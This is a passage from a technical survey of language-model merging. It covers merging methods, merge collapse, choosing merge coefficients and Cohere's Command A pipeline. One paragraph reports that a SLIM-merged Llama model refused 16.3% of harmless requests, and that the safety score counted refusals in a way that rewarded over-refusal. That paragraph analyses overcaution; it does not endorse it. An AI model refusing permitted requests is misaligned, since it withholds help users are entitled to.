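| Equal-weight average | 20.6 / 23.6 | 33.5 / 40.5 | 48.1 / 54.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 28.7 / 30.9 | 39.6 / 43.7 | 58.2 / 62.3 |
| TIES | 28.6 / 31.1 | 36.5 / 39.5 | 51.1 / 59.8 |
| DARE with TIES | 28.1 / 29.1 | 34.7 / 37.0 | 51.5 / 55.1 |
| Greedy soup | 24.3 / 27.3 | 36.6 / 44.1 | 56.3 / 61.1 |

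Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that TIES, with or without DARE, gives the best merges at every size if the experts train past their validation optimum. Their accuracy scores do not support this, because task arithmetic and greedy soup both had higher best scores than TIES on the two larger models. The best-length scores also overstate every method's performance, because they use the best training length for each skill separately, and a single merged model may not have reached them all. TIES did clearly lead on safety. Its best 4-billion-parameter merge refused 68.5% of harmful requests, compared with 50% for task arithmetic and 25.5% for the average.

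The average may have done badly partly because of how the adapters were combined. The correct average of two updates is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the B and A matrices separately and then multiplying them gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

which halves each expert's contribution and adds two products that no training run produced. With five adapters, each trained product has a weight of only 1/25, and there are 20 untrained ones. Kozodoi and colleagues do not specify which calculation they used. On the smallest model, their average scored below the unmerged model's 26.1 at every training length, which is surprising for a merge that should apply only a fifth of each update.

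Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, had asked the same question about older and mostly smaller models. They trained experts on eight image tasks and seven language tasks for 2 to 2,048 steps, and retuned task arithmetic and TIES for every merge. The next table gives each method's best mean accuracy at any training length, then its accuracy at 2,048 steps.

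| Experts | Equal-weight average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, all parameters trained | 65.9 / 65.9 | 72.7 / 69.8 | 75.8 / 73.8 |
| Images, LoRA | 65.4 / 60.3 | 67.0 / 61.1 | 66.9 / 50.7 |
| Language, all parameters trained | 65.2 / 65.0 | 73.7 / 70.1 | 75.7 / 72.2 |

Training experts for longer often made them more accurate but their merges less accurate. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the language experts' own accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, while the accuracy of their task arithmetic and TIES merges fell by more than three points each. When all parameters were trained, the accuracy of the equal-weight average hardly changed, but it was the lowest of any method throughout. Total scale may explain both results. An average of seven or eight experts applies only a small part of each update, so larger updates from longer training can offset some of the added interference.

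The two studies agree that long training harms an equal-weight average of LoRA experts, but they disagree about TIES. Long training harmed TIES the most in Horoi and colleagues' LoRA experiments, but improved it in Kozodoi and colleagues'. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their higher adapter rank, 16 instead of 8, explains the difference, because Horoi and colleagues had found that higher ranks reduced the damage. But less damage would not explain an improvement. Tuning may be a better explanation, though neither paper tests it. Kozodoi and colleagues report no search over the scale of TIES. If that scale was too small for lightly trained experts, longer training would have helped simply by enlarging their updates.

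### Do memorised examples cause the damage?

Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorisation. They ranked the training images by difficulty, using the size of a model's errors early in training. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth accounted for more than half of the loss. To measure memorisation, they trained 40 models per dataset, left different images out of each, and compared the confidence of models that had trained on an image with that of models that had not. The difference in confidence rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 for hard images, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones.

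Merging mostly damaged what the experts had learned about hard images. The hardest 30% of training images accounted for more than half of those that an expert classified correctly but the merged model did not. Horoi and colleagues infer that late training makes changes specific to a few examples, and that these changes interfere when experts are merged.

Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation, however. Removing the hardest 1% to 10% of images from training made the merges worse, so the experts learned something from those images that helped the merge. The interference measurements are also ambiguous. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the share of parameters with conflicting signs rose only from 7.8% to 8.0%. The reported variance rose more than sixfold, but its formula measures distance from the starting checkpoint, not disagreement between experts. So the clearest change late in training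 was that the updates grew.

Stopping training early worked well for the tuned methods. On the language tasks, one stopping rule ended training after 269 steps on average, and TIES then scored 77.0%, compared with 72.2% at 2,048 steps. The same rule lowered the equal-weight average's score from 65.0% to 62.8%, so developers who plan to use equal weights cannot assume that the shortest training is best.

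### Model size, starting checkpoint and number of experts

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav et al., 2025) merged two to eight experts built from either a pre-trained or an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM-2, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. Merging worked better with larger models and stronger starting checkpoints, and larger models could be merged in greater numbers. At the largest sizes, the choice of merging method made little difference. Merges of eight large experts often outperformed jointly trained models on tasks outside the training data. *MergeBench* later found similar effects of size and instruction tuning in open models.

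The benefit of size is less consistent in Kozodoi and colleagues' smaller models. With experts trained for the usual length, task arithmetic recovered 39% of the experts' gains at 0.8 billion parameters, 71% at 2 billion and 89% at 4 billion, while TIES recovered 39%, 38% and 4%. The 4-billion figures leave out code because the unmerged model has no score for it. Longer training greatly improved TIES on the largest model, so a badly chosen scaling factor could be hiding the benefit of size.

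*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a formula to the loss of merged models. In outline, the loss with k experts is

loss ≈ floor + tail/k.

The floor is the loss that merging approaches as experts are added, and it falls as the model gets larger. The tail is the rest of the loss, which shrinks as 1/k when k experts are merged. Two experts remove half of it, four three-quarters and eight seven-eighths, so most of the gain comes from the first few experts. The formula fits averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE on several model architectures. It has the same shape as the variance formula in Wang and colleagues' argument about expert count, but here the 1/k pattern comes from measured losses.

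This pattern could help a developer decide when to stop training new experts. But it describes typical behaviour, and results vary more between sets of experts when the sets are small. A formula for overall loss also cannot show whether a merged model has lost one skill, as several of the merges described earlier lost tool use.

### When a merge collapses

Some merges do much worse than the starting checkpoint. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, count a merge as collapsed if its mean score on six general tests is more than 10 points below the starting checkpoint's, or if its perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeds 100. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a value of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

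Lee and colleagues' main example combines Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, two public experts built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They shrink the longer task vector to the length of the shorter one, average the two, and add a fraction of the average to the starting checkpoint.

| Model | Mean of six tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 68.1 | 83.8 | 56.7 |
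| Mathematics expert | 61.5 | 83.8 | 34.1 |
| Code expert | 64.8 | 82.4 | 59.8 |
| 0.3 of the average update | 63.4 | 69.2 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 of the average update | 49.5 | 23.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.7 of the average update | 35.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Full average update | 28.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The starting checkpoint and both experts each solve more than 80% of the GSM8K problems, but the full average solves none. A shared starting checkpoint therefore doesn't guarantee that averaging will work.

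Lee and colleagues try to predict such collapses from the weights alone. They treat each entry of a task vector as a useful change common to all the experts plus independent noise with variance v. Averaging K experts reduces the noise variance to v/K, and multiplying the average by c gives the noise a standard deviation of c√(v/K). They estimate v by I, the variance of the entries across the experts. The score is then

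c√(I/K).

They chose a threshold for the score from nine merges, then used it to predict the outcomes of 14 more before testing them. Twelve predictions were correct, compared with nine if they had always predicted "harmless". The score flagged three of the five collapses and raised no false alarms. Across the 22 merges in their main comparison, it flagged five of the seven collapses and none of the 15 harmless merges. But all seven collapses involved Qwen2.5 models, and four of the five it flagged included Qwen2.5-Coder.

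A simpler measure, the size of the average update, ignores disagreement between the experts but separated collapsed merges from harmless ones in all 22 cases. The smallest value among the collapsed merges was 23 times the largest among the harmless ones. This is consistent with the growth in update size that Horoi and colleagues measured. Measures of conflict between the experts' updates were worse than guessing, because harmless merges often had more conflict than collapsed ones. That weakens the case for methods such as TIES that are designed to resolve sign conflicts.

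One of the missed collapses, a merge of Qwen2.5-Coder with its own instruction-tuned version, shows why disagreement alone is a poor guide. Their task vectors are probably very similar, so the variance between them is low even though both models are far from the starting checkpoint. The merge applied half of their average update and scored 39.3, while the starting checkpoint and the code expert both score above 64. Lee and colleagues merged only the feed-forward layers and kept the starting checkpoint's attention layers, so part of the damage may come from combining an expert's feed-forward layers with attention layers that were not trained with them.

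In a separate experiment, they tested how training can make a merge collapse. They trained one copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion tokens, their merge scored 55.4, close to the starting checkpoint's 56.1. They then trained both experts on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each expert improved in its own domain, but the merge fell to 35.8, as the predictive score had indicated. The higher learning rate, rather than the extra tokens, probably caused most of the change. They estimate that at the original rate, the predictive score would have reached the threshold only after about 7.5 billion tokens.

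Lee and colleagues also propose a repair that keeps only the largest 0.1% of the entries in the average update and shrinks them. This restored the Math and Coder merge to 67.8 on the six tests. But the repaired update is only 2.2% as long as the average update, and shrinking every entry of the average equally, to the same total length, scored 68.1. The repair therefore works largely by staying close to the starting checkpoint. It had a small advantage on code, solving 65.9% of HumanEval problems in a separate test, compared with 62.8% for the starting checkpoint and 62.2% for the uniformly shrunken merge.

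A merge can be harmless without keeping the experts' skills. Lee and colleagues multiply the average by 1/K by default, so with eight equally long task vectors, each expert has a coefficient of 1/64 and the total scale is 1/8. When they merged two to eight of their own experts this way, every merge scored within a point of the starting checkpoint. This shows little about how many experts a model can absorb, because the total scale fell as the number of experts rose.

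Averaging is even riskier when the models don't share a starting checkpoint. Fan, Hou and colleagues (*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, 2026) padded smaller Qwen models to the shape of larger ones before averaging. Adding a few per cent of a 14-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one raised the mean score from 74.2% to 75.3%, but nearly equal mixtures often collapsed.

### Public models that nobody trained to be merged

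Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged models that different people had published for their own purposes, rather than experts that one team had trained on separate skills. They chose 12 models fine-tuned from each of four checkpoints, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They merged random sets of 2 to 10 models, and all 12 together, then measured mean accuracy on 16 benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning.

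Some of these models have conflicting aims. The smaller Llama group includes the five *MergeBench* experts, one of which is a safety expert trained to refuse harmful requests, and a model modified to stop refusing.

Hitit and colleagues tested six methods. Model Stock averages the models, then moves the result back towards the starting checkpoint. It moves the result further if the task vectors point in different directions. TSV-M, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting split the update to each weight matrix into separate directions and change their relative strength; Iso-C makes them all equally strong. The table shows the mean change in accuracy from the starting checkpoint, in percentage points, averaged over the four groups.

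| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TSV-M | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Hitit and colleagues' "task arithmetic" was an equal-weight average, because their software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. It beat the starting checkpoint in every merge of six or more models. Its gains also follow the 1/k pattern, with 1.23 − 2.5/k falling within 0.16 points of the mean change for every number of models k they tested. This includes single models, which scored 1.11 points below the starting checkpoint on average.

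Hitit and colleagues also report that, for three of the four starting checkpoints, the average beat the best model that went into it, but their figures do not establish this. They list 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B models as better than the supposed best one, which is impossible. That model scored 54.5, below the starting checkpoint's 55.3, which a quarter of the individual models exceeded. For the larger Llama model, the merges did not beat even the reference score they used.

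One reason for the small gains is that the public models' task vectors are nearly at right angles, so their average is short and the merged model stays close to its starting checkpoint. Multiplying the average by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 barely changed accuracy. When Hitit and colleagues summed the task vectors instead of averaging them, accuracy fell quickly as the scale increased. They argue that TIES and the methods that change the strength of directions work best when large changes represent a coherent skill. In a random collection of models, these methods may preserve or amplify unrelated changes.

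Update size may again explain much of the damage. TSV-M and Iso-C moved the merged models several times as far from the starting checkpoint as the other methods, and Hitit and colleagues do not report tuning the scale of either. When Lee and colleagues applied Iso-C to their Math and Coder experts, the mean score was 29.3 at a scale of 0.5 but 66.6 at 0.1. A smaller scale might also have prevented much of the loss on public models.

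The benchmarks are another reason results from controlled studies do not carry over. Those studies usually test the skills the experts learned, so the starting checkpoint has plenty of room to improve. Here only a quarter of the public models beat their starting checkpoint on the 16 benchmarks, so merging had few gains to combine. One of the Llama models, for instance, was trained to control household devices. An average might have kept that skill, but none of the benchmarks would have detected it.

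Hitit and colleagues attribute the problem to the mixture of purposes and support this with a further experiment on Qwen3, in which they merged three medical models, three mathematics models, and all six together. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the six-model merges did about as well in each domain as the three-model merges, so combining two clear specialities caused little interference. But the experiment compares merges only with other merges, so the results would look the same if all the merges had kept little of what the experts learned.

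Public models also differ in how far they have moved from their starting checkpoint. The larger Llama group, for example, includes Swallow, which went through a long period of further training on Japanese text. When one task vector is much longer than the rest, its model has more influence on the merge even if the coefficients are equal. A company that trains its own experts can control this, as Cohere does by keeping them compatible, but someone merging public models usually gets only the final checkpoint. The developer chose that checkpoint for how well it works alone, and its training may have continued well past the best point for merging. Horoi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also publish an intermediate checkpoint from about when validation accuracy stops improving.

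## How the merging weights are chosen

A linear merge of N experts needs N coefficients. Developers can fix them in advance, calculate them from the experts' parameters, test candidate merges on benchmarks, or fit them to data. Using more information can improve the choice, but it takes more compute, and noisy measurements can make the coefficients worse.

### Equal weights as a default

Suppose the coefficients must sum to 1, and let c* be the set with the highest true score. If the score M changes smoothly, its slope at the peak is zero, so a small error in the coefficients has only a second-order cost:

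M(c*) − M(c) ≈ ½(c − c*)ᵀA(c − c*).

Here A describes how sharply the score falls as the coefficients move away from their best values. Halving the error in the coefficients cuts the loss in score to a quarter. Equal weights have a fixed error, the gap between 1/N and the best coefficients, while fitted weights have a random error because the developer estimates them from a limited number of test questions. Fitting helps only if its typical error is smaller than the fixed error of equal weights.

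As an invented example, suppose a merge of two experts loses 40(c − c*)² points, where c is the first expert's coefficient and c* is its best value. If c* is 0.6, equal weights lose 0.4 points. A fitted coefficient that is right on average but has a standard error of 0.15 loses 0.9 points on average, so fitting is worse than equal weights. If c* is 0.8, equal weights lose 3.6 points, and fitting is better.

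Errors this large are plausible with a validation set as small as Cai and colleagues', which has 151 questions. If one merge is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.2/151), or 3.6 percentage points. A set this small can reveal that a merge has collapsed, but it can't reliably rank two merges whose scores differ by half a point.

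Forecasters have known a similar result for decades. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that a simple average of several forecasts often beats more complicated weightings, partly because it has no weights to estimate. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's analysis, in which equal weights can beat estimated ones whenever the best weights are close to equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that estimated weights can be further from the best ones than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that variability in the underlying forecasting models can easily hide the effect of changing the weights. The parallel with merging is only an analogy, because forecasters average predictions and their squared error is exactly quadratic in the weights, whereas a merged network's performance can collapse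 abruptly.

Equal weights are a worse default when the experts overlap or differ in quality. With two mathematics experts and one code expert, for example, mathematics gets two-thirds of the total weight. The imbalance can be harder to see when the experts are checkpoints from a single training run. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained one model in four successive stages (mathematics, search, online retail and instruction following), then averaged the four checkpoints equally. Each checkpoint contains all the earlier updates, so the average applies the whole mathematics update, three-quarters of the search update, half of the retail update and a quarter of the instruction-following update. Compared with the final checkpoint, the average was better at mathematics and search but worse at the two later skills, and its score on retail tasks fell from 29.6% to 11.8%.

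### Greedy soup and grid search

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed greedy soup in *Model soups* (2022). The method selects which models to include and weights them equally. It ranks the models by accuracy on held-out questions, starts with the best, and tries adding each of the others in turn, keeping a model if the accuracy of the average does not fall. For N models this takes 2N − 1 evaluations, and the result cannot be less accurate than the best single model on the held-out questions.

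With 72 image classifiers trained on the same task, greedy soup reached 81.03% accuracy on the ImageNet test, compared with 80.38% for the best single model and 79.97% for the equal-weight average. But on five related tests with different kinds of images, the equal-weight average scored 51.45% and greedy soup 50.75%, so selecting models on one test slightly reduced accuracy on the others.

When the experts have different skills, the result of greedy soup depends heavily on which validation score it uses. In Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, greedy soup beat the equal-weight average at all three model sizes. Lee and colleagues instead judged each addition by perplexity on 50 Wikipedia texts, and greedy soup rejected both the mathematics and code experts and returned the starting checkpoint. Neither expert had been trained to predict Wikipedia text better, so that score did not measure what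 they had learned.

A grid search also varies the weights. If N coefficients are multiples of 1/m and sum to 1, the number of possible mixtures is

(m + N − 1)! / (m! (N − 1)!).

Six experts can be merged in 3,003 ways if their weights are multiples of 0.1 that sum to 1. If the weights can have any sum, and each can take any of the 11 values from 0 to 1, there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, combinations. Developers therefore test a small sample, as Cohere did by hand, or fit a formula that predicts the scores of untested mixtures.

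Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, looked for the best merging coefficients in order to use them as proportions of training data. They tested 40 mixtures and trained a separate predictor for each capability, such as mathematics or code. A developer can then search the predictions for the balance of skills they want and confirm the best candidate with a real merge. In a test with mathematics and code, merged models and models trained on the mixtures gave much the same ranking of the mixtures, although their scores differed.

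### Fitting a surface to a few merges

A two-level simplex lattice needs far fewer points than a grid. It contains each expert alone and each pair of experts in equal parts, so six experts need 6 + 15 = 21 evaluations. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, use this design, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for experiments on mixtures. If M_k is the score of expert k and M_ij the score of the equal mixture of experts i and j, SLIM predicts the score of any other mixture as

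M̂(c) = sum of c_k(2c_k − 1)M_k + sum over pairs of 4c_i c_j M_ij.

This is the only quadratic function that matches all the measured scores. An optimiser then finds the coefficients with the highest predicted score, which takes seconds and no further tests. Suppose two experts score 60 and 50 and their equal mixture scores 62. If c is the first expert's coefficient, the predicted score is 50 + 38c − 28c², which peaks at 62.9 when c = 0.68.

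With more experts, the formula has to extrapolate. For eight experts, the predicted score of the equal-weight average is 1.75 times the mean score of the pairs minus 0.75 times the mean score of the single experts. Jeong and colleagues tested the formula on 150 random mixtures of eight experts for each of two starting checkpoints, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation between predicted and measured mean scores was 0.94 for Gemma and 0.96 for Llama, with typical errors of 1.9 and 1.1 points. Predictions for single skills were less reliable, with a correlation of −0.24 for mathematics on Gemma.

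The next table gives mean scores over five skills, first on the benchmarks that guided the search and then on five held-out benchmarks. MetaGPT sets each coefficient in proportion to the squared length of the expert's task vector, without running any tests. The evolutionary search repeatedly generates new candidates near the best ones found so far.

| Method | Merges or models tested | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
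|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0 | 50.1 / 40.0 | 43.3 / 33.2 |
| MetaGPT | 0 | 62.4 / 50.6 | 47.1 / 35.5 |
| One coefficient for all experts | 21 | 52.0 / 39.5 | 50.2 / 37.6 |
| Best single expert | 8 | 58.5 / 49.8 | 54.8 / 46.5 |
| Best point on the lattice | 36 | 65.3 / 52.1 | 57.4 / 43.2 |
| SLIM | 36 | 66.2 / 50.3 | 56.6 / 47.3 |
| Evolutionary search | 200 | 67.4 / 49.0 | 64.6 / 45.5 |

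SLIM beat the equal-weight average by 10 to 16 points in every comparison. Its 36 evaluations took 5.2 GPU-hours on Gemma. At that rate, 3,003 evaluations would take about 430 GPU-hours.

Most of the advantage came from leaving experts out. On Gemma, SLIM selected two instruction-following experts and the safety expert, with coefficients of 0.29, 0.45 and 0.26. On Llama, it gave 0.70 to one instruction-following expert and 0.30 to the safety expert. The largest coefficient in both merges went to the developer's official instruction-tuned model, which was already competent at most of the skills. The best point on the lattice, an equal-weight average of two experts, did about as well as SLIM overall, scoring higher on Gemma's held-out tests and lower on Llama's. These results are evidence against averaging every available expert, but they do not show that a good subset needs finely tuned weights.

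Other searches also nearly drop some experts. In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), one expert had a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.06 in several of the best merges, and the redundant expert differed between model families.

A search can exclude a good expert because of how it formats its answers. One of the Llama mathematics experts scored only 7.1% on the mathematics test that guided the search, because the scoring program did not recognise its answer format. On the held-out mathematics test it scored 38.4%, the best of the eight experts.

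The selection also depends on which questions are in the benchmarks. Jeong and colleagues resampled the questions 1,000 times. On Gemma, the best lattice point switched to a different pair of experts in 41% of the resamples, while SLIM always kept the same three. On Llama, SLIM changed its set of experts in 26% of resamples, compared with 8% for the best lattice point. SLIM also overestimated the score of its chosen merge by 2.2 points on Gemma and 1.4 on Llama, because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the estimate.

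### Fisher weighting and RegMean

Instead of testing merges, a developer can use data to estimate which parameters matter to each expert. Fisher weighting gives every parameter its own coefficients:

θ_merged = (F₁θ₁ + … + F_N θ_N) / (F₁ + … + F_N).

*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) defines the importance Fᵢ as the average squared derivative of expert i's log-probabilities with respect to the parameter. Calculating it requires example inputs from the expert's domain and a backward pass through the network, but no correct answers, because the expert's own predictions serve as the outputs.

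In the earlier one-parameter example, the three experts had values of 1.06, 0.97 and 1.03. If the parameter is eight times as important to the second expert as to each of the others, Fisher weighting gives 0.985, compared with 1.02 for the equal-weight average. Fisher weighting therefore keeps part of the decrease that the second expert's skill may depend on.

The formula minimises the sum of Fᵢ(θ − θᵢ)², so it treats each expert's loss as a separate quadratic function of each parameter and ignores interactions between parameters. Including these interactions would require a matrix with 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 4 billion parameters.

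RegMean, which Jin and colleagues introduced, accounts for some interactions by working on whole layers. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of one linear layer in expert i, and let Xᵢ hold the inputs that reach the layer when the expert processes its own training data. RegMean finds the matrix W whose outputs are closest to every expert's outputs, minimising the sum of ‖XᵢW − XᵢWᵢ‖². The solution is

W = (X₁ᵀX₁ + … + X_NᵀX_N)⁻¹ (X₁ᵀX₁W₁ + … + X_NᵀX_N W_N).

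RegMean reduces to the equal-weight average if all the experts' input statistics XᵢᵀXᵢ are the same. If mathematics text activates only some of a layer's inputs and code activates only the others, RegMean takes the weights for the mathematics inputs from the mathematics expert and the weights for the code inputs from the code expert. The merged layer then keeps the full update for each skill, which an average cannot do.

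A team can calculate XᵢᵀXᵢ in one forward pass and share it without sharing the training data, although storing it takes about as much memory as the model. RegMean also assumes that each layer of the merged model receives the same inputs as in the experts, but merging the earlier layers changes those inputs. Jin and colleagues had to shrink the off-diagonal entries of XᵢᵀXᵢ, usually by a tenth, because the exact solution produced broken models for some architectures.

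In Jin and colleagues' tests on small language models, RegMean consistently beat both equal weights and Fisher weighting. Results on newer models are mixed. With Cai and colleagues' experts, RegMean and Fisher weighting both beat the equal-weight average at 4 billion parameters but fell behind it at 8 billion. *RegMean++* (2025) reports lower mean scores for RegMean than for task arithmetic, with 34.0 against 37.7 on Llama-3.2-3B and 43.5 against 45.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. In the same tests, the equal-weight average was comparable to RegMean or better.

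The data used to estimate importance may explain some failures. Lee and colleagues estimated Fisher importance for their mathematics and code experts from 100 Wikipedia texts. The merge scored 47.5 on their six general tests, far below the starting checkpoint's 68.1. A parameter's importance for predicting Wikipedia text may have little to do with its importance for mathematics or code.

### Coefficients learned by gradient descent

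AdaMerging treats the coefficients as parameters to train and leaves the experts fixed. It learns either one coefficient per expert or one per expert for each layer. With five experts and 32 layers, the second version has 160 coefficients. It needs inputs but no correct answers, because it minimises the entropy of the merged model's predictions,

H(p) = −sum of p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the probability of option v. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one option. The original method was for classifiers. *CoMerge* (2026) adapts it to language models by averaging the entropy over all the tokens in generated responses.

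The method relies on more confident merges usually being more accurate. This may not hold for generated text, because a model that repeats itself endlessly can be very confident. Lee and colleagues trained AdaMerging's coefficients on 128 unlabelled web texts. The merge of their mathematics and code experts scored only 51.6 when they used the same overall scale as for other methods. The merge matched their own repair method only after they tuned the scale separately.

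Training data with correct answers removes the need for that assumption. Lotfi and colleagues learned coefficients for ten adapters by minimising the loss on examples from all 256 tasks, and the result beat equal weights. One set of coefficients for the whole model worked better than a separate set for each layer. The layer-by-layer version includes the shared one as a special case, so its worse test loss must come from overfitting or incomplete optimisation. For Wortsman and colleagues' image classifiers, however, learning coefficients by layer raised accuracy from 80.89% to 81.37%. Both methods need examples from every task, which removes one of the main reasons to merge instead of training jointly.

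### Choosing the ratio and the total scale

Each coefficient can be written as cᵢ = S × rᵢ, where S is the total scale and the shares rᵢ sum to 1. Equal weights, greedy soup and SLIM all keep S at 1, so only the shares vary. Trying several values of one shared coefficient keeps the shares equal and changes only S.

Kim and colleagues varied both the relative sizes of the coefficients and their total when they merged five experts as a starting point for distillation. Unequal coefficients with a total of 2.1 gave the best result of the fixed merges. Scaling the same coefficients down to sum to 1 gave a worse result. Equal coefficients with the larger total helped but did not match the best result.

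Their scores before distillation also show that the effect of one coefficient depends on the others. The finance expert had a coefficient of 0.2 in both the equal-weight average and the merge whose coefficients total 2.1, but its score fell from 69.0% in the first to 66.0% in the second, which reduces recovery from 62% to 43%. Since the finance update was the same, the loss came from the other experts' larger updates.

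The best overall scale for the coefficients depends on the ratio between them. Jeong and colleagues multiplied SLIM's coefficients by 1, 1.5 and larger factors. On Gemma, a factor of 1.5 gave the best mean score on the selection benchmarks and raised the held-out mean from 50.6 to 53.7. On Llama, doubling the coefficients reduced the code score from 57.2% to 0.4%. Yet the best Llama merges from the evolutionary search had coefficients totaling 2.5 to 2.8, spread over more experts.

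The length of the combined update may explain the difference. If the task vectors are equally long and at right angles, two experts with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 produce an update 0.76S times as long as one task vector, while eight experts with equal shares produce one 0.35S times as long. The same total scale S therefore moves the two-expert merge more than twice as far from the starting checkpoint. This makes any fixed limit on coefficients hard to transfer between merges. An example is the limit of about 1.5 in *Merge and Conquer* (2026), a study of adding languages to instruction-tuned models, where task arithmetic typically collapsed above that value.

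Searching over the ratio and the scale at once is harder. When Jeong and colleagues let each of eight coefficients vary freely between 0 and 1, an evolutionary search with 36 evaluations scored 7 to 8 points higher than the same search with a fixed total on Llama's selection benchmarks, but 4 to 11 points lower on Gemma's held-out benchmarks. Choosing the ratio first and then testing a few scales takes less compute, though it can miss ratios that work well only at a larger scale.

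### What the search should maximise

Every search needs a single score to compare merges, and the choice of score can change which weights the search selects. The table breaks down the Llama results on the selection benchmarks.

| Skill | Starting checkpoint | Equal-weight average | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 8.3 | 20.3 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics | 54.1 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Code | 48.4 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
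| Translation | 48.9 | 51.6 | 32.5 |
| Safety | 2.8 | 21.9 | 81.2 |
| Mean | 32.5 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| Smallest change from the start | | +2.7 | −16.4 |

SLIM maximised the mean score, so a large gain in safety could offset a large loss in translation. A developer who requires every skill to improve would choose the equal-weight average. Comparing the two merges by their lowest raw score would still favour SLIM, 32.5 to 20.3, because raw scores also reflect how hard each test is. An objective based on the worst skill therefore needs to measure each skill against its starting score or its expert's score.

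Flaws in the component scores also affect the mean. The safety tests counted only refusals of harmful requests, so refusing too much could raise a model's score. SLIM's Llama merge refused 16.3% of harmless requests, more than any of the ten other methods or variants in that comparison. Without the safety score, the merge fell from first place to third on the held-out tests.

If the merged model will be trained further, choosing the weights by its score before that training can be a mistake, even if the score is accurate. Of the four unequal ratios that Kim and colleagues tried for their medical and instruction-following experts, a medical coefficient of 0.8 gave the lowest mean recovery before distillation but the highest after it, 105.4%. Distillation brought instruction following to nearly the same level from every starting ratio, but medical skill still depended on how much the merge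 had kept.

Worst-skill objectives are also more sensitive to noise. When Jeong and colleagues rescaled SLIM's Gemma merge by a factor of 1.5, the mean score was 0.4 points higher than with the scale left at 1, but the lowest skill score was 0.7 points lower. On the held-out benchmarks, the factor of 1.5 was better by both measures. If five benchmarks are equally noisy and independent, their mean has less than half the standard error of any one of them, so choosing weights by the worst skill requires more test questions per skill.

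## Reports from models built for release

Researchers built most of the models described so far to study merging, and few had more than 10 billion parameters. Companies have also merged experts in models they release to customers. Cohere merged experts at two points in the training of Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses that it released in 2025. Cohere describes the work as the first large-scale attempt to combine several parallel lines of expert training in this way.

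### The two merges in Command A

After pre-training, Cohere alternated between training one model and training several copies of it in parallel:

1. It fine-tuned the pre-trained model to follow instructions.
2. It trained six copies of this model on example responses. They specialised in code, mathematics, safety, multilingual tasks, long documents, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search tool finds.
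3. It merged the six experts.
4. It trained six new experts in the same areas, all starting from the merged model.
5. It merged these six as well.
6. It trained the result further, to improve its style and repair damage from merging.

Cohere calls the second set of experts reinforcement-learning experts in its overview, but describes their training as offline preference optimisation in its section on merging. This is partly a difference in terminology. For example, the code expert learned from stored responses paired with test results or human preferences, using an algorithm that Cohere classes as reinforcement learning.

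If θ_S is the first merged model and τᵢ is the update that expert i learned from there, the second merge is

θ_S + c₁τ₁ + … + c₆τ₆, where the coefficients sum to 1.

Each second-round expert contributes only part of its update, but the merge keeps everything already in θ_S. Averaging 12 experts at once with equal weights would have scaled each update to one-twelfth of its size. The second-round experts also started from a model with some ability in every domain, which was the condition under which tool use survived merging in the controlled experiments.

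Cohere also merged models within individual experts. At each supervised stage, the code team trained several models that differed only in their random seed and merged the best ones, usually two or three after the first stage. Cohere found that the merged model was always a better starting point for further training. For the multilingual expert, averaging models trained with different seeds helped slightly after supervised training but not after preference training.

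One reason Cohere gives for using linear merges is that a merge of merges is still a single weighted sum. If the code expert is an equal-weight average of three runs and has a weight of 0.24 in the larger merge, each run has a weight of 0.08. This makes a complicated pipeline easier to follow, but merges combine this way only when no training happens between them. Cohere's two main merges don't reduce to a single weighted sum of the 12 experts' parameters, because the second set of experts was trained after the first merge.

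### Choosing the weights by hand

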